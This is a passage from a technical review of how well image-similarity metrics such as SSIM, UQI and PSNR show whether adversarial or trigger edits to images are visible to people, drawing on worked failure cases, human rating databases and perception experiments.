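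For images, Venkataramanan and colleagues recommended the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the local scores divided by their mean. It equals 0.138 for the nine zero windows and 0 for identical images. However, it also equals 0 if every window scores 0.5, so an edit that damages the whole picture evenly would get the same score as no edit. An earlier proposal divides the lowest 6% of local scores by 4,000. In a 32 by 32 image, this pushes 29 windows to nearly zero even if the picture is unedited, so a patch that lowers the scores of nine of them barely changes the result. Venkataramanan and colleagues found that this method did worse than the plain average on all four of their collections.

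The easiest remedy for an attack paper would be to report the lowest local score next to the mean. The lowest local score is 0.65 for the white square in the corner and 0.983 for the one-level noise, which correctly ranks the square as the more visible edit.

### Faint noise over the whole picture

The earlier example of ±2 noise showed that SSIM is lower in flat windows than in textured ones. Other strengths follow from the same formula:

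| Noise | PSNR | Flat window (variance 0) | Light texture (variance 100) | Strong texture (variance 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 level | 48.1 dB | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| ±2 levels | 42.1 dB | 0.936 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| ±4 levels | 36.1 dB | 0.785 | 0.942 | 0.991 |
| ±8 levels | 30.1 dB | 0.478 | 0.802 | 0.967 |

UQI is 0 when any noise is added to a flat window, which probably contributes to its very low scores for noisy photographs. In a 2002 test by Wang and colleagues, a noisy copy of the "Lena" portrait had a UQI of 0.39, while a contrast-stretched copy with the same mean squared error of 225 had a UQI of 0.94.

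The choice of images affects the score as much as the attack does. Adding ±4 noise to an image that is half clear sky and half strong texture gives a mean SSIM of about 0.89, while the same noise gives 0.99 on an image with strong texture throughout. An attack paper can therefore report a better average just because its test images have more texture.

Martini (2024), in *Measuring objective image and video quality*, describes SSIM as a version of PSNR that accounts for the picture's content. If an edit does not change the local means, the luminance factor is 1, and SSIM can be computed from the squared error and local variances. JPEG compression nearly meets this condition. In one test photograph, the mean brightness stayed between 145.83 and 145.94 across a wide range of compression levels. On six standard photographs, SSIM computed this way was almost indistinguishable from the full calculation.

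Wang and Bovik spread noise evenly over a portrait and observed that it looked severe on the face and negligible in textured areas. Their map of local SSIM scores showed the same pattern. It is less clear whether SSIM discounts noise in texture by the right amount. It gives ±8 noise in strong texture the same score as ±1.4 noise on a flat background, and only viewers can confirm whether the two are equally hard to see.

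A window can score high because it contains texture or an edge, even when the noise is in a smooth part of it. On a smooth wall next to an edge where brightness jumps from 50 to 200, noise of ±8 scores 0.48 away from the edge. In a window centred on the wall, three pixels from the far side of the edge, the same noise scores 0.97, because the edge raises the variance of the whole window. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller, in *Understanding SSIM*, found wide bands of high scores along the edges of a computer-generated street scene, although the noise was equally strong on both sides.

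They also show the opposite error. They added 6 levels to alternate pixels of a photograph and subtracted 6 from the rest, in a checkerboard pattern, then made a second copy with the pattern reversed. In their judgement the pattern has little or no visual impact. In a flat area both copies have a variance of 36 and their covariance is −36, so

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{-72 + 58.52}{72 + 58.52} = -0.10, \qquad \mathrm{UQI} = -1$$

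This is the lowest possible UQI. The comparison is somewhat artificial, since an attack paper compares an edited image with a clean one. Against a clean flat area, the ±6 pattern would score 0.62, which is still low for a pattern that may be invisible.

*Understanding SSIM* bases its claims about visibility mostly on its authors' impressions from one calibrated monitor. Those impressions are enough evidence for the glaring cases, but they are weaker support for the claim that the checkerboard is invisible.

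### A brightness shift

Adding 10 levels to every pixel changes neither contrast nor correlation, so only the luminance factor falls. For a window with mean $\mu$ it becomes

$$l = 1 - \frac{100}{\mu^2 + (\mu+10)^2 + 6.50}$$

Brightening a patch uniformly by 10 grey levels gives an SSIM of 0.999 if the patch's original mean is 200, 0.995 if it is 100, 0.80 if it is 10 and 0.06 if it is 0. Outside dark areas, SSIM barely changes under a shift that a viewer comparing the two pictures would probably see. Wang and Bovik brightened a portrait of Einstein by about 18 levels, and it still scored 0.987.

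Venkataramanan and colleagues regard this behaviour as a strength. If the relative change in brightness is $\Lambda$, so that the new mean is $\mu(1+\Lambda)$, then except in dark windows

$$l \approx \frac{2(1+\Lambda)}{1+(1+\Lambda)^2}$$

The luminance factor $l$ depends only on the relative change $\Lambda$, consistent with Weber's law for just-noticeable differences. The derivation supports the factor's form but not its scale, because it doesn't link any particular score to one just-noticeable difference. Setting $l$ to 0.99 gives $\Lambda = 0.15$, so a window can brighten from 200 to 230 and still score 0.99, which *Understanding SSIM* describes as normally indicating indistinguishable images.

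In dark areas, SSIM instead overstates how visible a change in brightness is. Weber's law concerns amounts of light, but SSIM is computed from stored pixel values, which image files already space more finely in dark tones. SSIM therefore in effect corrects for a dark background twice. If the original is black, a copy at level 26 scores 0.01, so copies in the remaining 90% of the brightness range can only score between 0 and 0.01.

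Nilsson and Akenine-Möller show both errors in one picture of the moon. They substantially changed the brightness of the moon's surface and added the words "Houston, we have a problem!" to the dark sky, where most people would have difficulty seeing them. The SSIM map showed a larger error at the text than on the moon. A faint trigger on a black background may therefore score poorly even though nobody would find it, while a clearly visible change in a bright area may score well.

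### A one-pixel shift

Take a pattern of soft vertical stripes that repeats every 8 pixels, with a variance of 900, and move it one pixel to the right. The new picture looks the same as the old one. An 8 by 8 window holds exactly one repeat, so the means and variances don't change, but the correlation falls to $\cos(360°/8) = 0.707$:

$$\mathrm{UQI} = 0.71, \qquad \mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\times 0.707\times 900 + 58.52}{1800+58.52} = 0.72$$

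With the Gaussian window, SSIM is about 0.71 if the mean brightness is 128. SSIM is much lower for finer stripes. It is 0.03 for stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, because the correlation is 0, and −0.94 for stripes that repeat every 2 pixels, because the shift swaps light and dark.

Photographs behave similarly. Wang and Bovik scored the two shifted Einstein portraits at about 0.40, below a blurred copy (0.641) and a heavily compressed one (0.580). Slightly rotated copies scored 0.55, and a slightly shrunken one scored 0.51.

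Wang and Bovik call SSIM's sensitivity to shifts, rotations and changes of scale a drawback that contradicts the idea of structural similarity, since a small movement leaves the structure of the scene intact. With their remedy, complex-wavelet SSIM, all five moved, rotated or rescaled portraits scored between 0.916 and 0.933. The brightened portrait scored 1.000, so complex-wavelet SSIM is even less useful for checking brightness changes.

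The structure factor $s$ is much more lenient on smooth shading. In *Understanding SSIM*, Nilsson and Akenine-Möller compared a black-to-white gradient with its mirror image. The two slopes run in opposite directions everywhere, so the true correlation is −1. At 256 pixels wide, $s$ was nevertheless 0.86. The brightness changes by only one level per pixel, which gives each window a variance of about 2.2, and the constant $C_3$ of 29.3 overwhelms it:

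$$s = \frac{-2.2+29.3}{2.2+29.3} = 0.86$$

When they shrank the same pair to 16 pixels, the slope became 16 times steeper and $s$ fell to −0.90. They expected the reverse, since a reversed gradient is more obvious when it fills a large area. The luminance factor reflects some of the difference, but an edit that adds gentle shading across a bright picture can change the picture considerably while lowering SSIM only slightly.

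An attacker who warps images slightly may report a low SSIM for an edit that few people would notice. Experiments with human inspectors are a better guide to how visible the edit is.

### A change of hue

Greyscale SSIM cannot detect a colour change that leaves the grey value, usually $0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$, the same. For example, the red (200, 50, 50) has a grey value of 94.9 and the green (50, 126, 50) has 94.6. If an attacker changes a solid square from this red to this green, SSIM is above 0.99999 in every window inside the square, while PSNR over the three colour channels is only 8.4 dB.

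Scoring the colour channels helps less than one might expect:

| Way of handling colour | SSIM for the change from red to green |
|---|---|
| Convert to grey first | 1.00 |
| Brightness and two colour channels, weighted 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Plain average over red, green and blue | 0.72 |

*Understanding SSIM* includes a photographic example in which a red door and red window shutters visibly change colour, but the SSIM map shows high similarity there because the grey values match. The paper also takes three plain colours and lowers one channel of each until SSIM reaches about 0.99, and the difference is easy to see in all three pairs. The failure comes from converting the images to greyscale, not from SSIM's formula, so any measure that starts by discarding colour would have it too.

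In SSIM's defence, Venkataramanan and colleagues point out that most structural information in a picture is in its brightness. They acknowledge that colour distortions can considerably affect how good a picture looks, and they tested several colour versions of SSIM. One version, quaternion SSIM, treats a pixel's three colour values as a single quantity and raised the rank correlation with ratings on TID2013 from 0.63 to as much as 0.76.

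A simpler version took a weighted average of the three channels, and the best weight they found for each of the two colour channels was −0.3. With a negative weight, damage to the colours raises the score. If an edit leaves brightness alone and lowers both colour channels to 0.8, the result is

$$\frac{1 - 0.3\times 0.8 - 0.3\times 0.8}{1 - 0.3 - 0.3} = 1.3$$

which is higher than the 1 that identical images receive. A formula tuned to agree with quality ratings can therefore be useless for detecting a colour change. The "Enhanced SSIM" that Venkataramanan and colleagues finally released uses brightness alone. This is a reasonable choice for video compression, which was their main concern, but it leaves a colour-shifting attack undetected.

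An inspector who sees only the edited picture may have no reason to object to a natural-looking colour change, such as a red car made green. The score near 1 happens to match that inspector's judgement, but it is wrong as a measure of how visible the edit is.

### How much SSIM adds to squared error

All five examples follow from the way the formula divides the squared error in each window by that window's brightness or contrast. Several authors have worked out the consequences.

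*On the Mathematical Properties of the Structural Similarity Index* (Brunet, Vrscay and Wang, 2012) explains that SSIM does not give a true distance. A true distance obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Suppose an attacker brightens a flat window from 100 to 120 and then to 140. SSIM falls below 1 by 0.016 for the first step and 0.012 for the second, but by 0.054 when the final window is compared directly with the original. The losses from successive small edits therefore can't be added to get the total loss.

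Brunet and colleagues proved that the square roots of the losses do behave as distances. For the luminance factor and for the combined contrast and structure factor, these are

$$d_1 = \frac{|\mu_x-\mu_y|}{\sqrt{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}}, \qquad d_2 = \frac{\sigma_\delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}}$$

where $\sigma_\delta$ is the standard deviation of the edit within the window. Both are ordinary root-mean-square errors divided by the size of the signal. In the brightness example, the steps measure 0.128 and 0.108 and the direct route 0.232, as the inequality requires. Since SSIM subtracts the squares of these quantities from 1, small errors look smaller still. If the local means match, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a relative error of 0.1, and a score of 0.95 to 0.22.

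They also showed that, for either factor, the edits that keep the score above a given level form a ball, as they do under an $L_2$ limit, but the ball's size depends on the window and its centre is not at the original window. If the combined contrast and structure factor must stay at or above 0.9, an attacker can raise a window's contrast by about 60% but lower it by only 37% (ignoring $C_2$). An SSIM limit on one window is therefore much like a squared-error limit that grows with local contrast and allows larger increases in contrast than decreases.

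Dosselmann and Yang (2011), in *A comprehensive assessment of the structural similarity index*, questioned whether SSIM was ready for widespread use. They made five sets of ten damaged copies of each of 15 standard photographs, using noise, blur, compression, sharpening and coarser grey levels. They ranked the copies in each set by SSIM and by MSE. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.91 over the 75 sets, and the lowest was 0.64.

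This agreement is less damaging than it sounds, because the copies ranged from almost perfect to ruined, and any two measures that get worse with distortion would broadly agree over such a range. In the one set printed in full, MSE runs from 3.5 to 14,653. That set includes a blurred copy with an MSE of 567 and an SSIM of 0.12, and a noisy copy with an MSE of 692 and an SSIM of 0.51. The two measures disagree about which of these copies is worse, and the difference in SSIM is large.

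Wang and Bovik had shown pictures with equal MSE and very different quality. Dosselmann and Yang also did the reverse, producing five damaged copies of the "Barbara" photograph with SSIM between 0.45 and 0.50. They judged that the two noisy copies look better than the blurred and compressed ones. They argued that the well-known Einstein example works only because its designers chose the amounts of damage carefully, and that somewhat more noise or less blur would change the ranking. They made these comparisons by eye, but a panel of viewers isn't needed to show that equal SSIM doesn't guarantee equal appearance across different kinds of damage.

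Wang and Bovik give a good counterexample to the claim that SSIM is only squared error in another form. They added the same error pattern to two photographs, so MSE was 254 for both. SSIM was 0.931 for the first photograph, where the pattern followed the picture's own light and dark areas, and 0.653 for the second, where it did not and the damage looked much stronger.

When a paper compares several attacks on the same test images, SSIM provides some information that squared error does not about where each attack puts its changes. It gives higher scores to attacks that put them in bright or busy areas.

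### Viewing distance

Some of the disputed examples have no single right answer, because visibility depends on how large a pixel looks. *Understanding SSIM* compares a checkerboard of single black and white pixels with a uniform mid-grey, which gives an SSIM of 0.0036, and with its own inverse, which gives −0.9964. All three pictures look the same from far enough away, but close up the checkerboards are obviously different from the grey, so a score computed from pixel values alone cannot be right at both distances.

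Venkataramanan and colleagues recommend shrinking the images to suit the viewing distance before computing SSIM. Human sensitivity to patterns peaks between about 1 and 10 cycles per degree of visual angle, then falls quickly at higher frequencies. By their formula, a screen with 1,080 rows of pixels, seen from three times its height, can show patterns of up to 28.5 cycles per degree. A one-pixel checkerboard is near that limit, so it is hard to see. Averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels turns both checkerboards into the same grey, and SSIM becomes practically 1 for each comparison.

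The designers' usual shrinking rule works for video on a television, but it leaves images below 384 pixels unchanged, and attack researchers often use very small images. If a 32 by 32 image is enlarged to fill the television screen, its finest pattern has only 0.85 cycles per degree, and a viewer can easily make out individual pixels. At its original size, the image would be a tiny thumbnail, but its SSIM would be the same.

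The 2004 paper by Wang, Simoncelli and others offered SSIM as an "alternative complementary framework" to methods that estimate the visibility of errors. Those methods take viewing distance as an input. An attack paper that reports only SSIM omits both the visibility estimate and the viewing conditions that affect whether anyone can see the edit.

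## Rating experiments on ordinary distortions such as blur and compression

SSIM's reputation comes from experiments in which people rated distorted photographs. Most of the distortions were compression, blur or noise, and in most of the experiments they were easy to see.

### From seven copies of a portrait to 344 compressed photographs

UQI began with a demonstration on standard test pictures. Wang (2001), in *"Lena" Image with Different Types of Distortions*, damaged a portrait in seven ways and adjusted the amounts so that each copy had an MSE of about 225. Wang repeated the exercise with smaller errors in *"Goldhill" Image with Different Types of Distortions* and *"Couple" Image with Different Types of Distortions*. The UQI scores were:

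| Damage | "Lena" (MSE about 225) | "Goldhill" (MSE about 121) | "Couple" (MSE about 81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Contrast stretch | 0.937 | 0.950 | 0.962 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.649 | 0.829 | 0.881 |
| Speckle noise | 0.441 | 0.676 | 0.718 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.389 | 0.615 | 0.704 |
| Blur | 0.346 | 0.508 | 0.750 |
| JPEG compression | 0.288 | 0.496 | 0.676 |

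The order is the same for "Lena" and "Goldhill", but blur rises from sixth place to fourth for "Couple". The abstract of *A Universal Image Quality Index* reports "surprising consistency with subjective quality measurement" and a significant advantage over MSE. This demonstration guaranteed an advantage because all the copies had the same MSE, so MSE could not rank them. The highest score also went to a change that people can probably see, a constant shift that brightens every pixel by 15 levels (an MSE of 225).

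In 2004 Wang and colleagues ran a much larger test, in which the MSE varied. They compressed 29 colour photographs into 344 images with JPEG or its successor JPEG2000, choosing compression levels that would spread the ratings about evenly from worst to best. Between 13 and 25 people, mostly male college students, rated each image on a continuous line with five equal parts, from "Bad" to "Excellent". The researchers standardised each person's ratings, rescaled them to a range of 1 to 100 and averaged them. They then fitted a curve to convert each metric's scores into predicted ratings.

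| Metric | Correlation after fitting | Rank correlation | Root-mean-square error (points) | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UQI | 0.866 | 0.863 | 9.9 | 18.9% |
| PSNR | 0.905 | 0.901 | 8.5 | 15.7% |
| Sarnoff model | 0.956 | 0.947 | 5.8 | 6.4% |
| SSIM | 0.967 | 0.963 | 5.1 | 4.1% |

The Sarnoff model is a commercial program that simulates human vision. An outlier is an image whose predicted rating differs from the average rating by more than two standard deviations of the ratings. SSIM came first on every measure. UQI came last, behind even PSNR, so this experiment is evidence against using it.

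SSIM's advantage over PSNR shows in individual pictures. A compressed copy of the "Bikes" photograph had a lower PSNR than one of "Caps" (33.5 dB against 34.6 dB), but Wang and colleagues judged that it looked better, and its SSIM was higher (0.975 against 0.941). However, the raters were grading quality rather than looking for damage, and "Excellent" covered a fifth of the rating line, so a flawless picture and one with a faint but detectable flaw could both be rated "Excellent".

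### Later rating databases

Sheikh, Wang and colleagues call subjective experiments "cumbersome to design and expensive" in *Welcome to the LIVE Public-Domain Subjective Image Quality Database*. Researchers therefore test new metrics on shared collections of rated images. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings on four of these collections. Most of the figures come from *Exploring Quality Awareness via Memory-driven Distortion Patterns Matching* (2026), which introduces a new trained metric, and some of the LPIPS figures come from *BiRQA* (2026).

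| Database | Originals | Distorted images | Types of distortion | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE | 29 | 779 | 5 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.92 to 0.93 |
| TID2013 | 25 | 3,000 | 24 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.67 to 0.78 |
| KADID-10k | 81 | 10,125 | 25 | 0.67 | 0.78 | (training data) |
| PIPAL | 250 | about 29,000 | 40 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.55 to 0.57 |

The LPIPS figures for LIVE and TID2013 are for versions trained on KADID-10k. Small differences in such tables mean little, because *Exploring Quality Awareness* gives PSNR's correlation on LIVE as 0.81 in one comparison and 0.88 in another, even though PSNR involves no training.

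SSIM predicts human ratings less well than PSNR does on TID2013, which includes brightness shifts, contrast changes and altered colour saturation. These distortions resemble some attackers' edits more closely than compression does. One likely reason for SSIM's poor result is that greyscale SSIM misses much of the colour damage.

Whether SSIM outperforms PSNR depends on the type of distortion. On the LIVE database, SSIM orders blurred images much better than PSNR does (0.95 against 0.78), but PSNR is slightly better for white noise (0.985 against 0.969). On the CSIQ database, PSNR has a larger lead for white noise (0.963 against 0.897) and also leads for contrast changes (0.862 against 0.792). Of the distortions in these databases, white noise most resembles the faint pattern of many adversarial examples, so the ratings give no reason to prefer SSIM to PSNR for that kind of edit.

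PIPAL is the hardest of the four collections for SSIM. It contains the output of programs that restore blurry or noisy pictures, including 24 based on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which fill in plausible detail that may differ from the original. *PIPAL* (2020) reports that its creators deliberately limited severe damage. Raters chose between two images at a time, and the researchers converted the choices into scores with the Elo system used for chess players. *Image Quality Assessment for Perceptual Image Restoration* (2020) concludes that existing metrics have difficulty with such images, especially the GAN outputs. A restored picture can look natural even if its texture differs from the original at every pixel, but SSIM penalises the difference.

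Variants of SSIM do better than the 2004 version. Multi-scale SSIM reaches 0.90 on LIVE and 0.83 on KADID-10k, and *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (2021) reports that nearly all the best individual metrics in a very large comparison were variations on SSIM. Metrics trained on human ratings have since scored much higher on these databases. The metric from *Exploring Quality Awareness* reaches about 0.97 on both TID2013 and KADID-10k.

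### Rating damage and detecting a change

Grading quality is a different task from detecting a change. The 2004 paper cites a study by Silverstein and Farrell, which suggested that fidelity to the original correlates only moderately with image quality. Wang and colleagues also note that people score the same image differently when given different instructions. Someone told to look for tampering may well notice things that a student grading compressed photographs would ignore.

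KADID-10k comes closer to measuring visibility. According to *Local SVD-Entropy Maps as a Complementary Structural Representation* (2026), its raters saw the original beside the distorted copy and chose a grade from 1, "very annoying", to 5, "imperceptible". Each image received 30 ratings. A grade of 5 means the rater saw no damage. However, SSIM's correlation of 0.78 with the ratings covers all five grades, and a metric could reach most of that correlation by separating annoying images from mildly damaged ones.

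A standard formula shows how much a wide range can flatter a metric. Let $r$ be the correlation over all images and $u$ the spread of the metric's scores in a narrower group, as a fraction of their full spread. If the metric's errors are equally large everywhere, the correlation within the group is

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

In the 2004 test, SSIM's correlation was 0.967 and PSNR's was 0.905. For a group with a fifth of the full spread, the formula gives 0.60 for SSIM and 0.39 for PSNR. These lower figures are illustrations, because a metric's errors may well be smaller for faint damage than for heavy damage, and only an experiment on faint damage can settle whether they are.

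### Forced choices and same-or-different judgements

The data behind LPIPS include judgements of which of two distortions is larger and of whether a distortion is visible at all. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* collected forced choices of the first kind on about 188,000 sets, each with an original image patch and two distorted versions. Distances computed from deep network features, the basis of LPIPS, matched these choices better than SSIM and PSNR did. This is good evidence about which of two changes people consider larger, but not about whether they can see either one.

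The researchers also worried that people making forced choices can consciously decide what kind of similarity to look for, so they added the same-or-different test, with one-second exposures, on 9,600 pairs. These pairs are far more relevant to visibility. Each question has a correct answer, and *Deep Perceptual Similarity is Adaptable to Ambiguous Contexts* (2023) describes the distorted patches as barely distorted.

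Even so, the usual score for a metric on these pairs, mean average precision, does not provide a cut-off. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) describes the calculation. The researcher picks a threshold, predicts "same" for every pair whose distance is below it, and compares the predictions with people's answers. The researcher then repeats this for other thresholds and reports one average. A high average shows that the metric gives confusable pairs smaller distances than obviously different ones, but not which SSIM value separates them.

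The same pairs could give only a rough estimate of such a value. Each pair has only three answers, and each 64 by 64 pixel patch shows a small part of a typical photograph. The short exposures and the gap between them also make changes easier to miss, so an inspector who can switch between two pictures for as long as they like would probably find edits that these viewers called "same".

### Compressed images near the threshold of visibility

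Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression*, tested 27 metrics on images whose compression distortion was at or below the threshold of visibility. They describe this as the first systematic test of its kind. Their dataset has 300 images, made by compressing five photographs with six methods at ten levels each.

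The experimenters who built the dataset made faint damage easier to judge in one part of the experiment by enlarging the images to twice their size, doubling every pixel difference and alternating each compressed image with the original ten times a second. Viewers picked which of two images flickered more, or answered "not sure". In another part, viewers compared unexaggerated images and could switch between each one and its original. A statistical model combined the answers from both parts into a scale of just-noticeable differences (JNDs) for the unexaggerated images.

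One JND on this scale is a difference that a typical observer notices half the time. In a two-way forced choice it corresponds to 75% correct answers, since an observer who misses the difference still guesses correctly half the time. Of the 300 images, 115 were no more than one JND from the original and 185 were further away. The rank correlations with the human scale were:

| Metric | All 300 images | Up to 1 JND | Above 1 JND |
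|---|---|---|---|
| UQI | 0.518 | 0.378 | 0.456 |
| PSNR (brightness only) | 0.812 | 0.784 | 0.400 |
| LPIPS | 0.867 | 0.814 | 0.612 |
| SSIM | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.704 |
| Multi-scale SSIM | 0.927 | 0.855 | 0.763 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.960 | 0.852 | 0.893 |

Near the threshold, SSIM ranked fourth of the 27 metrics, ahead of LPIPS and slightly ahead of ColorVideoVDP, a detailed model of human vision that was best overall. Mohammadi and colleagues note that correlations are generally lower for faint damage than for visible damage, but SSIM's was higher. So for compression, SSIM's good correlations do not come only from heavy damage.

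UQI had the lowest correlation of all 27 metrics over the full set. For distortions up to one JND, its linear correlation with the human scale was only 0.004. A likely cause is the instability in flat areas that Wang and colleagues pointed to in 2004. People's judgements therefore give very little support to an attack paper that reports UQI as evidence of invisibility.

Some of SSIM's success near the threshold may come from the dataset's design. The 300 images form 30 series, one for each combination of photograph and compression method. The statistical model requires perceived damage within a series to fall smoothly as the file gets larger, so any metric that also improves steadily with file size orders each series correctly. Comparing different pictures and different kinds of damage is harder, and five photographs offer limited variety for testing it.

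The size of the errors matters more than the ranking if a paper wants to call an edit invisible. After Mohammadi and colleagues fitted a curve from SSIM to the JND scale, its root-mean-square error for images up to one JND was 0.265 JND. Under the model behind the scale, the share of observers who notice a difference of $d$ JND is

$$2\,\Phi(0.674\,d) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. About 26% of observers would notice a difference of 0.5 JND. If SSIM predicts 0.5 JND and is wrong by the typical amount, the true share is about 13% or 39%. Mohammadi and colleagues fitted the curve on the same 300 images, so errors on new pictures would probably be larger. For 77% of the images up to one JND, SSIM's prediction fell outside the 95% range of uncertainty in the human score.

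An earlier study, also of compressed images, ranked the metrics differently. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, Testolina and Ebrahimi compared metrics on high-quality compression using a more conventional rating method, and found that learned metrics, particularly DISTS, did better than PSNR and SSIM. In the 2025 benchmark, DISTS had a rank correlation of only 0.43 up to one JND. SSIM's lead near the threshold may therefore depend on the test procedure and the choice of pictures.

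### From compression to attackers' edits

Compression distorted every image in the 2025 benchmark. A compression program spreads its errors over the picture and is designed to put them where people are least likely to see them. A corner patch or a one-pixel warp does neither. Mohammadi and colleagues plotted the predictions of six metrics, including two SSIM variants, and found that accuracy varied considerably between compression methods, with clear errors for a method based on neural networks. Given this variation, nobody can assume that a score means the same for an added trigger as for compression.

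Of the edits attackers make, faint noise is the one that vision research helps most with. Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, compared 34 metrics with measurements of how well people see simple patterns. They found that SSIM gives too much weight to very fine detail, a fault that multi-scale SSIM reduces. SSIM may therefore exaggerate the visibility of pixel-level adversarial noise, which would make a high score for such noise stronger evidence that people won't see it. Mohammadi and colleagues, describing the same line of work, add that SSIM captures masking by texture well. These findings support using SSIM for noise but offer little evidence about patches, warps or changes of hue.

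The rating experiments provide even less evidence about local edits, because they validated the average score of a whole image. *Understanding SSIM* notes that, as far as its authors knew in 2020, nobody had tested the map of local scores with observers. The ratings therefore do not show how low the lowest local score can fall before people notice a patch.

A cut-off for invisibility also has to come from a detection experiment on the specific type of edit. Mohammadi and colleagues report that Ullah and colleagues used flicker tests to find numerical thresholds for undetectable JPEG compression. An attack researcher could run the same test on triggers or adversarial noise. Borrowing the JPEG thresholds would assume that people notice both kinds of change at the same score, and the brightened "Lena", which scored 0.989, is a reason to doubt that.

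## Experiments in which people judged adversarial images

Several groups of researchers have shown people adversarial images and asked them either to compare the edited picture with its original or to judge from the edited picture alone whether it was genuine. SSIM's rank correlation with people's answers was 0.94 in one experiment and 0.07 in part of another.

### Raising an edit until people notice it

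In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to find the point at which an edit becomes visible. Each participant started from an original photograph and pressed an arrow key to strengthen the edit one step at a time. They submitted the picture as soon as it looked different, and could step back to the original at any time.

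The experiment applied ten edits to each of three 299 by 299 pixel photographs (a panda, a macaw and a cat). Two were adversarial patterns, one from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack, and one from a related multi-step attack. The other eight changed a chosen set of colour values, all by the same number of levels. The smallest changed one colour value of one pixel, the largest changed the whole picture, and others changed scattered dots, the animal's eyes or a rectangle in the centre.

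Sen and colleagues added four trials to screen out careless workers. In these trials, the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20, and anyone who submitted a picture outside steps 18 to 22 in any of them was excluded. This left 42 of the 68 participants, so the thresholds describe fairly attentive viewers.

If a measure matches perception, it should put just-noticeable versions of a photograph equally far from the original, whatever the edit. Sen and colleagues tested SSIM on the panda photograph by comparing a shift of the whole picture with the FGSM pattern. The SSIM scores of the just-noticeable versions differed clearly between the two edits (p about $10^{-9}$), so SSIM failed the test. The pixel norms, earth mover's distance and distances inside a neural network failed similar tests.

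With 42 attentive participants, almost any simple formula would fail a test of exact equality, so the size of the mismatch matters more, and the published medians give a rough idea of it. For the FGSM pattern on the panda, the just-noticeable changes added up to 1,068,581 levels over 268,203 colour values, or about 4 levels each. For the shift of the whole picture, the just-noticeable change was 9.5 levels. On a flat area at level 100, noise of ±4 gives an SSIM of 0.785 and a shift of 9.5 levels gives 0.996. A panda's fur is not flat, so the actual scores differ, but the example shows that two just-noticeable edits can score very differently.

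Participants noticed a patch, a centred square of 101 by 101 pixels, when it differed by only 6 levels, a smaller difference than they needed to notice a change to the whole picture. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's border stood out against the black-and-white animal. The same edit to a uniform grey image of the same size at level 100 would give an SSIM of 0.997.

Of all the measures they tried, the pixel 3-norm came closest to a constant value. It cubes the size of each change, adds the cubes and takes the cube root. If an edit changes $s$ colour values by $a$ levels each, its $p$-norm is

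$$\|\delta\|_p = a\,s^{1/p}$$

The table applies this to the median thresholds for the panda.

| Edit to the panda | Values changed | Just-noticeable change | 2-norm | 3-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red value of 288 scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 levels | 976 | 380 |
| All colours of 96 scattered pixels | 288 | 31 levels | 526 | 205 |
| Centred square | 30,603 | 6 levels | 1,050 | 188 |
| Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 levels | 4,920 | 613 |

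Across these four edits, the 2-norm varies by a factor of about 9 and the 3-norm by a factor of about 3. No other $p$-norm could fit them perfectly either. Every $p$-norm predicts the same threshold for the first two edits because they change the same number of values, but people's threshold was nearly twice as high when only red was affected.

The 3-norm's advantage over SSIM is less certain than SSIM's failure to give just-noticeable images a constant score. Sen and colleagues divided each measure by its value between the original and a black picture, then ranked the measures by their spread over all the just-noticeable images. SSIM between a photograph and a black picture is usually near 0, so dividing leaves $1-\mathrm{SSIM}$ almost unchanged. Squaring $1-\mathrm{SSIM}$ first would have turned a loss of 0.1 into 0.01 and shrunk the spread considerably, even though the squared version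 ranks every image in the same order.

The procedure also makes changes unusually easy to see, because each key press replaces the picture with a slightly different one in the same place. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that a real inspector may not have the original, so edits slightly above these thresholds might still pass inspection.

### Grading the damage beside the original

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, ran a more conventional rating experiment. They applied six attacks at five strengths each to 12 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, producing 360 adversarial images. In a calibrated viewing room, eighteen people with no special training compared each adversarial image, always shown on the right, with the original on the left. They rated the difference from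 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible").

Liu, Zhou and colleagues later collected ratings on a much larger scale for *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*. They used 12 attacks to make 10,586 adversarial images from 400 photographs. They split 60 observers into four equal groups, and each group rated the images made from 100 of the photographs. These observers, too, saw the original alongside each adversarial image.

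The table gives the rank correlations with the average ratings in both experiments. The MAD (most apparent distortion) metric treats faint and heavy damage differently.

| Measure | Fezza and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 | 0.868 |
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.885 |
| $L_2$ norm | 0.958 | 0.885 |
| Multi-scale SSIM | 0.942 | 0.853 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.827 |
| UQI | 0.907 | not tested |
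| $L_0$ norm | 0.915 | 0.182 |
| $L_\infty$ norm | 0.645 | 0.657 |

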